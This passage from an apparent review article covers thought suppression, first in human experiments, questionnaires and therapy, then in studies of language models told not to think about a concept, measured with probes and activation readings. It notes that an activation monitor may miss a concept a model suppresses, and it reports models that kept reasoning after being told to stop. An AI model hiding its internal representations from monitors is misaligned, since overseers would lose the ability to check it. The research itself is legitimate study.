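| Sillence, and Peterkin, helmet | Both groups | Whether the pictures seemed to obey the child | Anxiety, button-pressing and thought control |

A better experiment would vary watching and suppression independently. Four groups would either think freely or suppress a thought, with or without wearing a machine. Suppose people thinking freely had 2 target thoughts without the machine and 3 with it, while people suppressing had 4 without it and 8 with it. Watching would then add only 1 thought for the first pair of groups but 4 for the second, which would suggest that a scanner is mainly a problem for people who are already fighting a thought. The experimenters could then remove the machine, let everyone think about anything, and look for a rebound in this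 second period.

A sham scanner should affect people in this experiment as much as a real one, because people who believe in a scanner can't tell whether it works if it gives no feedback. A working decoder is needed only if the consequences must depend on what people are really thinking. People might then be penalized for a thought they hadn't noticed, and might start checking themselves more closely to find out what they had done. None of the experiments described so far combines a working decoder with a penalty for the thought.

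In decoded neurofeedback, a scanner measures how closely a person's brain activity matches a target pattern, and the person receives feedback based on the match, usually without knowing what the pattern represents. *Unconscious Manipulation of Conceptual Representations with Decoded Neurofeedback Impacts Search Behavior* (Margolles, Elosegi and colleagues, 2024) describes using this method to influence how people's brains represented a concept without their awareness, which affected how they later searched for things. If feedback could also train people away from a pattern, they might have a thought less often without trying to suppress it. An experimenter could test this by penalizing the pattern in two groups and telling only one of them which thought it represents. If knowing which thought to avoid makes it return, the informed group should have more intrusions.

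## Questionnaires, patients and everyday life

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder knows which thought to avoid without being told, and may have fought it for years. Experiments with white bears and fake scanners can't reproduce that, so psychologists have also asked people how they deal with unwanted thoughts in their own lives. A few have had people suppress real worries or cravings for days at a time.

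### A questionnaire about suppressing, and about failing

In 1994, Wegner and Sophia Zanakos published the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire meant to identify people who habitually suppress their thoughts. People rate its 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 15 to 75. *Attachment style, thought suppression, self-compassion and depression* gives two example statements, one about having thoughts that one tries to avoid and another about always trying to stop thinking about one's problems.

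Scores are fairly stable over time. According to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's web page *White Bear Suppression Inventory (WBSI)*, scores taken a week apart correlate at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and scores taken three weeks to three months apart correlate at 0.69. People with high scores tend to have more symptoms of depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Niczyporuk lists other studies that link high scores to post-traumatic stress disorder, eating disorders, gambling, drug cravings and severe pain.

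Suppressing thoughts could make people ill, but the illness could equally well come first, because someone who has many upsetting thoughts has more to suppress.

Another problem is that some of the questionnaire's statements are about having intrusions rather than trying to avoid them, as Rassin (2003) pointed out in *The White Bear Suppression Inventory (WBSI) Focuses on Failing Suppression Attempts*. Someone who suppresses thoughts successfully will disagree with those statements and score lower than someone who tries just as hard and fails. Even the statement about having thoughts that one tries to avoid measures both intrusions and suppression, because a person without troubling thoughts can't truthfully agree with it.

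### Scoring the two parts separately

Several teams have therefore split the questionnaire into an intrusion scale and a suppression scale, and Niczyporuk reviews their results. In a 2009 study by Schmidt and colleagues, only the intrusion scale predicted depression and anxiety. Kennedy and colleagues found much the same in adolescents, except that those with higher suppression scores were *less* likely to have generalized anxiety disorder. Rassin's own results were mixed, since the suppression scale predicted depressive symptoms in healthy people and general psychological problems in patients. *Fifteen Years Controlling Unwanted Thoughts* (Feliu-Soler and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the research as showing that the intrusion scale correlates moderately with anxiety and depression, while the suppression scale correlates with neither.

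People who have more intrusions also tend to suppress more, so the two scales are correlated. Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how suppression (S) would relate to depression (D) among people with the same level of intrusions (I):

partial correlation = (r_SD − r_SI × r_ID) / √((1 − r_SI²) × (1 − r_ID²))

Suppose, with invented figures, that suppression correlates with depression at 0.30 and with intrusions at 0.60, while intrusions correlate with depression at 0.50. The numerator is then 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50, or zero, so suppression is unrelated to depression after controlling for intrusions. A questionnaire that weighted suppression and intrusions equally would still correlate with depression at about 0.45.

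Niczyporuk argues that researchers should always control for intrusions in this way, but doing so could hide real harm. If Wegner was right, suppression hurts people by causing intrusions, so comparing people with equal numbers of intrusions would remove that effect. The better evidence against harm is that, in most studies, the suppression scale has little relationship with symptoms even before this correction. If suppression caused many intrusions and these caused depression, people who suppress more should be more depressed.

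Rassin also developed the Thought Suppression Inventory, which has separate scales for intrusions, attempts at suppression and successful suppression. Van Schie and colleagues later revised it and found that people who reported more successful suppression had fewer intrusions and fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder. These people also scored lower on the White Bear Suppression Inventory, as we'd expect if that questionnaire mainly measures failed suppression. People who reported more attempts at suppression had more symptoms, but they had more intrusions too, and the researchers did not separate the two.

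The newer questionnaire has its own weaknesses. Its scale for suppression attempts is less reliable than the other two, and people who feel well may simply assume they are good at controlling their thoughts. Some statements on the original intrusion scale are also hard to distinguish from symptoms. *Understanding Dysregulated Behaviors and Compulsions* quotes examples such as being unable to concentrate and having emotions too intense to control. A depressed person would agree with both, even if no particular thought kept coming back.

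Most researchers have kept using the older questionnaire anyway. Niczyporuk counted 21 citations of the article introducing the revised inventory by mid-2025, and about 900 of the 1994 article over the same period.

### Four days with an unwanted thought

Questionnaires can't show whether suppression causes intrusions, but an experimenter can test this by randomly assigning some people to suppress a thought they really have. Trinder and Salkovskis did this in 1994. Each participant chose a negative thought that intruded on their daily life and recorded every occurrence for four days. Whenever the thought came, one group tried to suppress it, another deliberately thought about it, and a third only recorded it. The suppression group had more intrusions than either other group and found them more uncomfortable.

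This is immediate enhancement. The comparison is with people who only recorded their thoughts, not people who were concentrating on the thought, so it shows roughly how suppressing a thought differs from leaving it alone.

The result conflicts with the pooled laboratory evidence, in which suppression without cognitive load reduced target thoughts. In daily life people may be under such a load, since they are often busy or short of sleep, and their effort is bound to lapse over four days. The suppressors also had more reason to watch for the thought than people who only recorded it, and they may have written down brief intrusions that the others ignored.

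A seven-day study provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Long term consequences of suppression of intrusive anxious thoughts and repressive coping* (2006), people with a repressive coping style, who habitually avoid upsetting feelings, had the most intrusive thoughts about events that had made them anxious. The researchers concluded that this style might help in the short run and backfire later. Habitual repressors also forgot blocked words most reliably in Stramaccia and colleagues' meta-analysis, so being good at blocking word pairs may not protect people from their own memories. But researchers can't randomly assign a coping style, and the repressors may have differed from other people in ways unrelated to suppression.

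### Smokers who tried not to think about smoking

Erskine, Georgiou and Kvavilashvili (2010), in *I suppress therefore I smoke*, looked for a rebound in behavior. They recruited smokers who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no plans to quit, and 85 of them completed the study. Each night for three weeks, the smokers recorded how many cigarettes they had smoked and how stressed they had felt. In the second week, 30 of them also tried not to think about smoking, 29 tried to think about it as often as they could, and 26 only kept recording. The researchers told everyone to smoke as usual.

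The suppressors smoked less than both other groups during the second week and more than both during the third. Erskine and colleagues point out that this pattern would mislead someone trying to quit. Suppression would seem to work, and when they later smoked more, they would have little reason to blame something they had stopped doing the week before.

The pattern was statistically very clear, with group membership accounting for about 48% of the variation in how people's smoking changed between the second and third weeks. But people smoke so regularly that even a small change stands out. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the suppressors smoked only four or five more cigarettes than the other groups in the third week, when a typical participant smoked about 120.

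The suppression group may also have been making up for cigarettes they had skipped earlier. Averaged over the second and third weeks, the three groups smoked about the same amount, so suppression seems to have postponed some cigarettes without adding any. A craving for nicotine after a week of smoking less could explain this without a lingering monitoring process. The researchers counted cigarettes, not thoughts, so the study can't show whether thoughts of smoking rebounded.

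Two earlier experiments partly fill this gap. Salkovskis and Reynolds (1994) found that people trying to smoke less had more thoughts about smoking if they suppressed them than if they only monitored them. Erskine (2008) reported that people who suppressed thoughts of chocolate for five minutes then ate more of it than a comparison group in what they believed was an unrelated taste test. Catching up is a less likely explanation for this result, because five minutes is a short time to go without chocolate.

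Suppression also made the smokers more stressed. Their stress ratings rose in the second week and fell in the third, while the other groups' ratings hardly changed. But stress doesn't seem to explain the extra smoking, because the people who had been most stressed did not increase their smoking the most.

Before the study began, Erskine and colleagues had everyone fill in the White Bear Suppression Inventory. Scores correlated at 0.22 with the number of times people had tried to quit smoking, accounting for about 5% of the variation in quit attempts. The researchers took this as a link between suppression and failure to quit, but repeated attempts to quit could also give people more cravings to suppress. Nosen and Woody adapted the questionnaire to thoughts about smoking and scored its two parts separately. People who had failed to quit had higher intrusion scores than those who had succeeded,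 but their suppression scores were no different.

### What people make of an intrusion

Two parents might each have a sudden thought of dropping their baby. One finds it odd and forgets it. The other concludes that only a dangerous person would think such a thing, and starts checking for any sign of the thought. The second parent suffers even though, at first, both have had the thought equally often.

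Many clinical psychologists think obsessions develop this way. In their view, how often a thought occurs matters less than what people believe it reveals about them, and thought-action fusion is one such belief. Suppression does the most damage when someone thinks they must control the thought to prevent harm, because every intrusion then looks like a dangerous failure.

Purdon and Clark (2001), in *Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals*, measured separately how suppression affected a thought's frequency and the distress it caused. They randomly assigned 219 people without a clinical diagnosis to suppress or not suppress a neutral, positive or obsession-like thought. Suppression did not make any kind of thought more frequent, but people who suppressed an obsession-like thought felt more discomfort, which counting intrusions alone would have missed. Rassin's volunteers,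 however, felt less anxious and guilty when they suppressed a disturbing thought, so the emotional effect isn't consistent either.

In *Thought suppression and its effects on thought frequency, appraisal and mood state*, Purdon and other researchers studied 50 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They reminded each patient of their most upsetting obsession and had them keep track of it over two four-minute periods. They examined how suppression affected the thought's frequency, how patients interpreted their failures to control it, and how these interpretations affected their distress and mood. Citing Purdon's research, Niczyporuk concludes that failed suppression can lead to frustration and low mood, particularly in people who believe it is important to control their thoughts.

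In the encyclopedia article *Thought Suppression* (2020), Christine Purdon argues that research on thought frequency is inconsistent and that its results depend heavily on how experimenters set up their studies. She suggests that psychologists treat persistent thoughts as threats inside the mind rather than as products of failed suppression. People keep noticing a spider in the room because they are afraid of it, and a frightening thought might hold their attention in the same way. This would explain why an obsession persists when the thought of a white bear doesn't. It also implies that making the thought less frightening should help more than making people better at avoiding it.

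### Facing the thought

Patients who keep avoiding a thought they fear never find out whether it is accurate, and they never get used to it. In exposure therapy, they instead deliberately bring on the feared thought or memory, usually with a therapist, and stay with it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder also refrain from the rituals they normally use to feel safe, such as checking the stove.

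In early experiments with such patients, discomfort faded on its own even when they did not perform their rituals. *Understanding and treating obsessive compulsive disorder* (Salkovskis, 1999) describes this as the scientific basis of the treatment. When Roper and Rachman (1976) repeated the procedure in patients' homes, people with checking compulsions became much less uncomfortable if the experimenter was in the room. Perhaps they felt that someone else was keeping watch. Being observed therefore doesn't always make people more anxious about what they might think or do, although the experimenter couldn't read their thoughts and wasn't threatening to punish them.

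Exposure works well enough that clinical guidelines recommend it as a first treatment for both obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. A treatment can work without reversing the original cause, so this success doesn't show that suppression causes intrusions, though clinicians often take it as evidence against suppression. Patients may suppress their thoughts *because* they have so many intrusions. In these two disorders, some of the association with suppression is true by definition, because the diagnostic criteria include attempts to avoid or suppress the thoughts.

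Therapists don't always tell people to face their thoughts, either. Some ask patients who worry constantly to postpone each worry until a set time of day, which requires them to break off the thought when it comes. Going over a traumatic event immediately afterward may be a mistake. Psychological debriefing, in which people discuss a trauma soon after it happens, has proved ineffective or even harmful, and the World Health Organization advises against it. Playing a visual game such as Tetris in the first hours seems to do more good. Niczyporuk cites studies in which similar tasks reduced later intrusions by more than 60%, though a recent replication across several laboratories did not fully support the method. People who play Tetris aren't necessarily trying to suppress anything, but they aren't dwelling on the event.

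To find out whether habitual suppression causes a disorder, researchers would have to assign some people to suppress upsetting thoughts for months and follow their mental health. Mamat and Anderson's three-day training study is the closest anyone has come. They report that ethics approval for such research is hard to get because many psychologists assume that suppression is harmful.

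## Language models told not to think about something

Language models are much easier to experiment on than patients. Researchers can tell a model not to think about bread, read its activations while it works, and repeat the trial thousands of times, changing a single word. Since 2025, several teams have run such experiments, and some report a white-bear effect.

The comparison with people is tempting because telling a language model not to mention a white bear puts the words "white bear" into its input. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each new token from the ones before it. The words "white bear" stay in the input, so they can affect every token the model produces afterward.

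### What a fair test would compare

This also makes the experiments hard to interpret. Mentioning a word usually makes it more likely to come up again, whether or not anyone has forbidden it, an effect psychologists call priming. Suppose a model's chance of writing "bear" next depends on the prompt as follows (the figures are invented).

| Prompt | Chance that the next word is "bear" |
|---|---|
| Says nothing about bears | 1% |
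| Mentions a white bear in passing | 6% |
| Forbids the model to mention a white bear | 4% |

Mentioning the bear made the word more likely, and forbidding it partly undid this. With the ban, "bear" is four times as likely as with the first prompt, which makes the ban seem to have backfired, but a third less likely than with the second. Only a figure above 6% would show that the ban itself made the word more likely.

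Human experiments mostly avoid this problem because the comparison groups hear about the bear too. Wegner told his comparison group to think about it, and participants in Mitchell and colleagues' brain-scanning study knew they could think about it during the periods of free thought.

To show immediate enhancement in a model, researchers therefore need a prompt that mentions the concept without forbidding it. To show a rebound, they also need a second period after lifting the ban. None of the experiments below includes such a period, so none can show a rebound in the sense used for people, even when the researchers use that word.

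### The chance of writing a forbidden word

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, built 5,000 prompts from a template. Each contained a topic, an instruction not to mention a particular word, and up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which stood in for cognitive load. For example, one prompt contained a request for a text about farm animals, a ban on the word "sheep", and distracting text about cows and pigs. The researchers then calculated how likely each of nine open (downloadable) models was to produce the banned word next.

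They expressed the result as surprisal, which measures in bits how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

effect = surprisal after the longest distracting texts − surprisal at the length being tested

Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 64 after a short distracting text and 1 in 1,024 after the longest ones. Its surprisal is 6 bits after the short text and 10 bits after the longest ones, so the effect is 4 bits. Each bit of difference means a doubling of probability, so "sheep" is 16 times as likely after the short text. Mann and colleagues call any positive value ironic rebound.

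Most of the models showed positive values soon after the ban. The effect was strongest when the distracting text was about the same topic, weaker when it was grammatical filler, and weakest when it repeated the surrounding text.

But with this baseline, the researchers can't tell whether the effect comes from forbidding a word or just from mentioning it. If the prompt had said that a neighbor keeps sheep, "sheep" would probably also have been more likely right afterward than a thousand tokens later. The researchers assume that the ban has worn off by the end of the longest texts, leaving the word's natural probability, but any priming from mentioning the word would have worn off too. They also describe a comparison with a prompt that leaves out the ban, which accounts for the length of the text but also removes the mention of the word.

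The result for text on the same topic also has a simpler explanation. A passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a likely next word even if nobody has banned the word.

The measure also can't show whether suppression fails most under the heaviest load, as Wegner predicted. The longest texts serve as the baseline, so the average effect at that length has to be zero.

The choice of models also matters, because five of the nine, including GPT-2 Small, were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. For such a model, an order not to mention sheep may work mainly as a clue that the text is about sheep.

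One of the newer models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no effect, and sometimes a negative one. Mann and colleagues suggest that more synthetic training data or a different architecture might explain this.

Mann and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model responsible for the effect. They tested attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, by disabling those in Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time and measuring how the probability of the forbidden word changed. About 27% of the more than 1,000 heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Between 15 and 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the total effect.

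This is better evidence about causes than a correlation would be, because disabling a head changes the outcome. But the heads that made the word more likely might do the same for any word that has just appeared. To find out, the researchers would have to disable those heads after a sentence that mentions sheep without banning the word.

A model may also use a forbidden word because it is the obvious one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) analyzes 40,000 responses to prompts that banned a word. Models were predictably more likely to break the ban when the context called more strongly for the word. For example, a model asked to name the capital of France without writing "Paris" is likely to fail, but it would have written "Paris" without the ban too. Priming by the ban caused some failures, but not most.

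### Probes that read the instruction

A model can avoid a word in its answer while still representing the concept internally. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used probes to look for such cases, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They took a request, such as to describe an arctic environment, and added either nothing or an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention a white bear, not to mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal, or not to mention flowers. They used 136 requests across 17 concepts, each in five versions, for a total of 680 prompts.

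The probes scored each concept from 0 to 1. The table shows the layer where a forbidden concept's score most exceeded that of a concept the prompt never mentioned.

| Tokens the probe read | Layer | Concept never mentioned | Concept forbidden | Model told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words for the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All tokens, averaged | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
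| Only the last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Probes detected the forbidden concepts far more easily than concepts never mentioned, but this result depends on which tokens were probed. A probe restricted to the words for the concept detects "white bear" in the instruction itself, and an average over all tokens also includes those words, so neither measurement reveals a hidden thought.

The scores at layer 0 support this. There, the network has looked up each word separately but hasn't combined it with the others, so it can't have followed any instruction. The probe reading the concept's own words gave a score of 0.80 whether the prompt said to include the concept or avoid it, compared with 0.22 when the prompt never mentioned it. Most of the difference was therefore present before the model could process the ban.

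The last token is a better place to look because it usually isn't part of the concept's name. There the forbidden concept scored much higher than the included one (0.67 against 0.37), but word order may explain the gap better than a white-bear effect. In the researchers' example, the ban ends with the words "white bear", while the instruction to include a bear ends with "in the description". In early layers, a token mostly carries information about itself and its neighbors, so the forbidden concept may have scored higher because its name was closer to the last token. The included concept scored slightly lower than one never mentioned, which suggests that little information about it had reached the last token by those layers.

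Deeper in the network, the order reversed. At layer 12, the probe on the concept's own words gave 0.83 for a forbidden concept and 0.90 for an included one. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that they did not find the full white-bear effect, in which a concept would be easier to detect when forbidden than when mentioned. That seems right, but their comparison prompt invites the model to write about the concept, which sets a high bar, as a comparison group of people concentrating on a bear would. A prompt that mentioned the concept only in passing would have been a fairer test.

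One prompt told the models not to think about a large white arctic mammal. It didn't name the bear, but probes still detected the concept in Llama and two other models. However, the description clearly implies a bear, and the researchers didn't test a prompt that gave the description without the ban. They therefore can't tell whether the ban strengthened or weakened the concept.

They also measured how similar in meaning the models' responses were to the forbidden concept. Responses under a ban scored slightly higher, by 0.012 on average, than responses to prompts that never mentioned the concept. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. But banning something unrelated, such as flowers, raised similarity to the original concept even more. About 12% of the responses to unrelated bans named the original concept outright, which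 would have raised their scores, so this comparison isn't quite fair either.

The researchers report that a direct ban reduced explicit mentions of the concept to zero, compared with 10% when the prompt never mentioned it. But they excluded responses that broke the ban from these analyses, and they report only 375 responses under the ban, compared with 408 in the other condition. If all 33 missing responses broke the ban, the true rate was about 8%.

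Attention heads offer the closest parallel to Wegner's monitoring process, because a head that keeps attending to the forbidden word could be checking for it. On average, the model attended slightly less to the concept's words under a ban than when told to include them. A few heads attended more, by at most about 7 percentage points. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports that models attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. A model may need to represent a word to avoid it, and doing so need not make the word harder to avoid.

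### Copying one sentence while avoiding another thought

The researchers who planted concepts in Claude models also told a model to copy an unrelated sentence and, while doing so, either to think about aquariums or not to think about them. They looked for the concept of aquariums only in the activations for the copied sentence, so the forbidden word was not in the text they measured.

The researchers measured how closely the activations matched the pattern for the word "aquariums", using the match with unrelated words as a baseline. All the Claude models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most of them, the match was above the baseline even when they were told not to think about it. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline in the final layer, just before the model chooses its next token. In newer models such as Claude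 Opus 4.1, it had faded by then, so the word had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

The difference was much smaller between statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions, so the models seem to respond to the instruction and not merely to a negative word near "aquariums". But the published results compare the positive version of each sentence with the negative one, so they don't show whether "don't think about aquariums" leaves the concept stronger or weaker than a passing mention does.

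The researchers also replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model that it would be rewarded or punished if it thought about aquariums. The results were very similar to those for direct instructions. The setup resembles the experiments in which people wore a fake EEG cap, but there the threat of an unpleasant noise nearly doubled intrusions among students with many obsessional symptoms, while the models represented the concept less under a threat than under a promised reward. To match the human experiment, the researchers would need to compare the threat with a prompt that mentions aquariums without promising a reward or threatening punishment.

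### Anthropic's test of passing mentions

In July 2026, Anthropic repeated the copying task with another tool, the Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Applied to a particular moment, it ranks the words the model is inclined to produce. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list in several layers.

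The team compared instructions to think about something, to ignore it, and no instruction at all. With no instruction, the target almost never appeared at the top of the list. It sometimes appeared there when Claude was told to ignore it, but much less often than when Claude was told to think about it. The instruction "don't think about" was less effective than "ignore".

The team also tried prompts that only mentioned the concept, and found that a passing mention could prime it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This comparison, which most of the other experiments lack, weakens the case for a white-bear effect. If "ignore" leaves the concept much weaker than a passing mention does, it probably reduces the priming without fully removing it. It is less clear whether "don't think about" does the same, since that wording worked less well.

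Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the result with what happens when people are told not to think about a white bear. The comparison is loose because Claude's baseline is a prompt that never mentions the concept.

A more interesting similarity is that when the forbidden concept appeared in the lens, "damn" and "failure" often did too. Something in the model seems to register the lapse, which is part of what Wegner's monitoring process is supposed to do. But Wegner also claimed that watching for a thought brings it back, and these words could be a response to the lapse rather than a cause of it. Researchers could test this by removing the patterns for "damn" and "failure" and checking whether that changes how often the forbidden concept appears.

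### A broader study finds little left over

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, gave the copying task to 25 open models from seven families. Each model copied 50 sentences, combined with ten concepts such as bread, milk and volcanoes. As in the Claude experiments, the researchers read the activations only for the copied words. They compared each instruction with a prompt that never mentioned the concept:

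*d′* = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

In Llama 3.1 8B, telling the model to think about a concept raised the concept's level by 14 standard deviations. Telling it not to think about the concept left the level 0.43 standard deviations below that of a concept never mentioned. In most other models, the level also rose sharply when they were told to think about the concept and stayed close to the unmentioned level when they were told not to. With the instruction not to think about it, the concept was slightly below the unmentioned level in 19 models and slightly above it in six, by at most 0.35 standard deviations.

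One consequence is that a monitor reading a model's activations may fail to detect a concept that the model is suppressing.

Kowalski and colleagues also tested control under a heavier mental load. They had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while following instructions to think about an unrelated concept. As the problems became harder, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, while its representation of the concept weakened only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The researchers did not repeat this with instructions *not* to think about the concept, which would be a closer test of Wegner's theory.

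### Why the studies disagree

The copying experiments used nearly the same task, but the Claude researchers often found traces of a forbidden concept, while Kowalski and colleagues found almost none. The results differ partly because the two groups counted different things.

| Experiment | Tokens measured | Forbidden concept compared with one never mentioned | Forbidden concept compared with one the model was told to use or think about |
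|---|---|---|---|
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Mostly the prompt | Much stronger | Slightly weaker in most layers |
| Copying task, Claude models | The copied sentence | Often stronger, though newer models lost the difference by the final layer | Weaker |
| Copying task with the Jacobian lens, newer Claude models | The copied sentence | Appeared more often | Appeared much less often |
| Kowalski and colleagues | The copied sentence | About the same | Usually much weaker |

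In the Jacobian lens experiment, a concept counted as present if it topped the list for any copied token in any layer. Kowalski and colleagues instead averaged over the whole sentence. If a concept rose by 10 units on one token out of 20 and stayed flat on the rest, the first method would probably count a lapse, while the second would record an average rise of 0.5. The researchers who used aquariums found that the concept spiked on particular tokens. Kowalski and colleagues found that what remained of a suppressed concept was strongest on punctuation and words such as "the", perhaps because those tokens carry less other information.

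Kowalski and colleagues report suppression for each model in the layer where it worked best, which makes suppression look stronger. The lens result makes it look weaker because it includes every layer and counts a lapse in any of them as a failure.

The two teams also measured the match between activations and concepts differently. Activations at a given moment have both a direction, which reflects what they represent, and an overall size. The Claude researchers compared only directions, while Kowalski and colleagues multiplied the two:

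concept strength = size of the activations × match in direction

Suppose the size is 100 and the match is 0.04 when nobody mentions bread, giving a strength of 4. After a ban, the size falls to 80 and the match rises to 0.05, so the strength is still 4. The first method shows a 25% increase in the bread concept, while the second shows no change. Kowalski and colleagues saw this pattern in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B. The second method isn't obviously better, because most language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. A smaller overall size may therefore do little to reduce the concept's effect on the rest of the network.

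Newer Claude models seem better than older ones at keeping a forbidden concept out of the final layer. Among the open models, however, newer members of a family usually scored lower on the researchers' overall measure of control. The two GPT-OSS models scored lowest, and even telling them to think about a concept hardly strengthened their representation of it. GPT-OSS-20B's low score in Mann and colleagues' experiment may therefore mean that the model responds weakly to such instructions, or represents its response in a form that these methods miss, rather than that it has good self-control.

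### Hiding an answer without ignoring it

The best evidence that a ban can backfire in a language model comes from a different task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and its answer and asked for reasoning that led from one to the other. Developers use such reasoning to train other models, so they want it to read as if the writer had not known the answer.

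An obvious solution is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Here the comparison is fair, because the model sees the answer whether or not there is a ban. Besides counting shared words, Peng and colleagues measured how much the answer influenced each step of the reasoning:

dependence = average of (uncertainty about the next token without the answer − uncertainty with it)

If a model has 3 bits of uncertainty about the next token without seeing the answer and 2.4 bits after seeing it, that token contributes 0.6 bits. The table shows the researchers' rescaled measures, where lower scores mean less influence.

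| Instruction | Words shared with the answer | Dependence on the answer at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Write the reasoning, with no ban | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 |
| A stronger version of the ban | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| Plan an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 |

The ban slightly reduced the number of shared words but increased the answer's influence on each step. Peng and colleagues explain this with Wegner's theory, suggesting that a model has to keep checking its text against the answer to avoid giving it away.

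That is possible, but they didn't observe any checking. They also told the model not to reveal the answer, which is different from telling it not to think about it. Someone writing a detective story has to keep the murderer in mind to hide them until the last chapter, so thinking about the murderer isn't a failure of suppression. The ban helped slightly on a third measure, how easily a reader could predict the answer from the finished reasoning, reducing the score from 52.3 to 50.6.

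Planning an outline worked better than any ban. It gave the model something definite to do instead, much as the red Volkswagen gave participants something else to think about in the second white-bear experiment. But the outline also changed how the model organized its writing, so the improvement may not come from having less to suppress.

### Models that keep reasoning

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would stop reasoning when told to. They switched the models' reasoning modes off or set them to the minimum, and told the models to give the final answer "directly without any reasoning". Another language model then judged whether each response still contained a visible step of reasoning, and human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgments.

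| Type of question | Responses with visible reasoning, no further instruction | Responses with visible reasoning, told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

On open-ended problems, the models kept reasoning in most responses despite a clear instruction to stop. But the instruction reduced reasoning for every type of question, so this is persistence rather than a white-bear effect.

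More likely, the models needed the reasoning to find the answer. When the five models whose reasoning modes could be switched off completely were told not to reason, their average accuracy on the open-ended problems fell by about 15 percentage points. Lei and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the same mathematics questions in different forms, without telling it not to reason. Its responses contained reasoning 90% of the time when it had to produce the answer, compared with 37% when it only had to confirm a proposed one. A person asked to multiply two large numbers would also find it hard to obey an order not to work them out.

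These figures cover only what the models wrote. A model that gives just the answer may still have done some of the reasoning in its activations, so a response without written reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning stopped.

### After the ban

One result from Kowalski and colleagues looks a little like a rebound. They told models to think about a concept only at the end of a sentence. In the last third of the sentence, the models represented it more strongly than when they were told to think about it throughout. White-bear experiments found the same pattern in people who first suppressed a thought and then concentrated on it.

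But models told to think about a concept only at the beginning of a sentence also represented it more strongly there, without having to suppress it first. So limiting the instruction to one part of the sentence may be enough to strengthen the concept in that part.

To test properly for a rebound, researchers could have a model copy two sentences. During the first, they would forbid the model to think about bread in one condition and mention bread without forbidding it in the other. Before the second, they would tell the model in both conditions that it may now think about anything. If the model thought about bread more while copying the second sentence after the ban than after the mention, that would be a rebound.

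Even then, the cause could differ from the one proposed for people. Wegner's monitoring process might linger in a person's brain after the instruction is gone. An ordinary language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so any lingering effect has to come from the text so far and the activations computed from it. If researchers deleted the ban after the first sentence and had the model process the remaining text from scratch, its activations would be the same as if the ban had never been there. Any rebound would disappear, unless the ban had changed what the model wrote.

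## Whether an emulated brain would have the rebound

The language-model experiments are a poor guide to what would happen in an emulated brain. Researchers can remove a ban from a language model by deleting it from the input. In an emulated brain, as in a person, an instruction would change the synapses and ongoing activity, and deleting the instruction would not undo those changes.

Language models and brain emulations also produce their behavior in different ways. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), the researcher Max Schons calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behavior without using the brain's architecture. An emulation has to produce the behavior for the same internal reasons as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates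 the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make up a memory, while an emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

A language model told not to think about a white bear might answer that the bear keeps coming back simply because people often write that. Its answer would be evidence about human writing, whereas an emulated person's would be evidence about how that person controls their thoughts.

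### How far brain emulation has come

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposed scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Current work on emulation builds on this proposal, and researchers have since made the most progress with small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
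| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and other basic behaviors |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Feeding, grooming and some visual responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimeter of cortex | The whole cortex, with inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimeter of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

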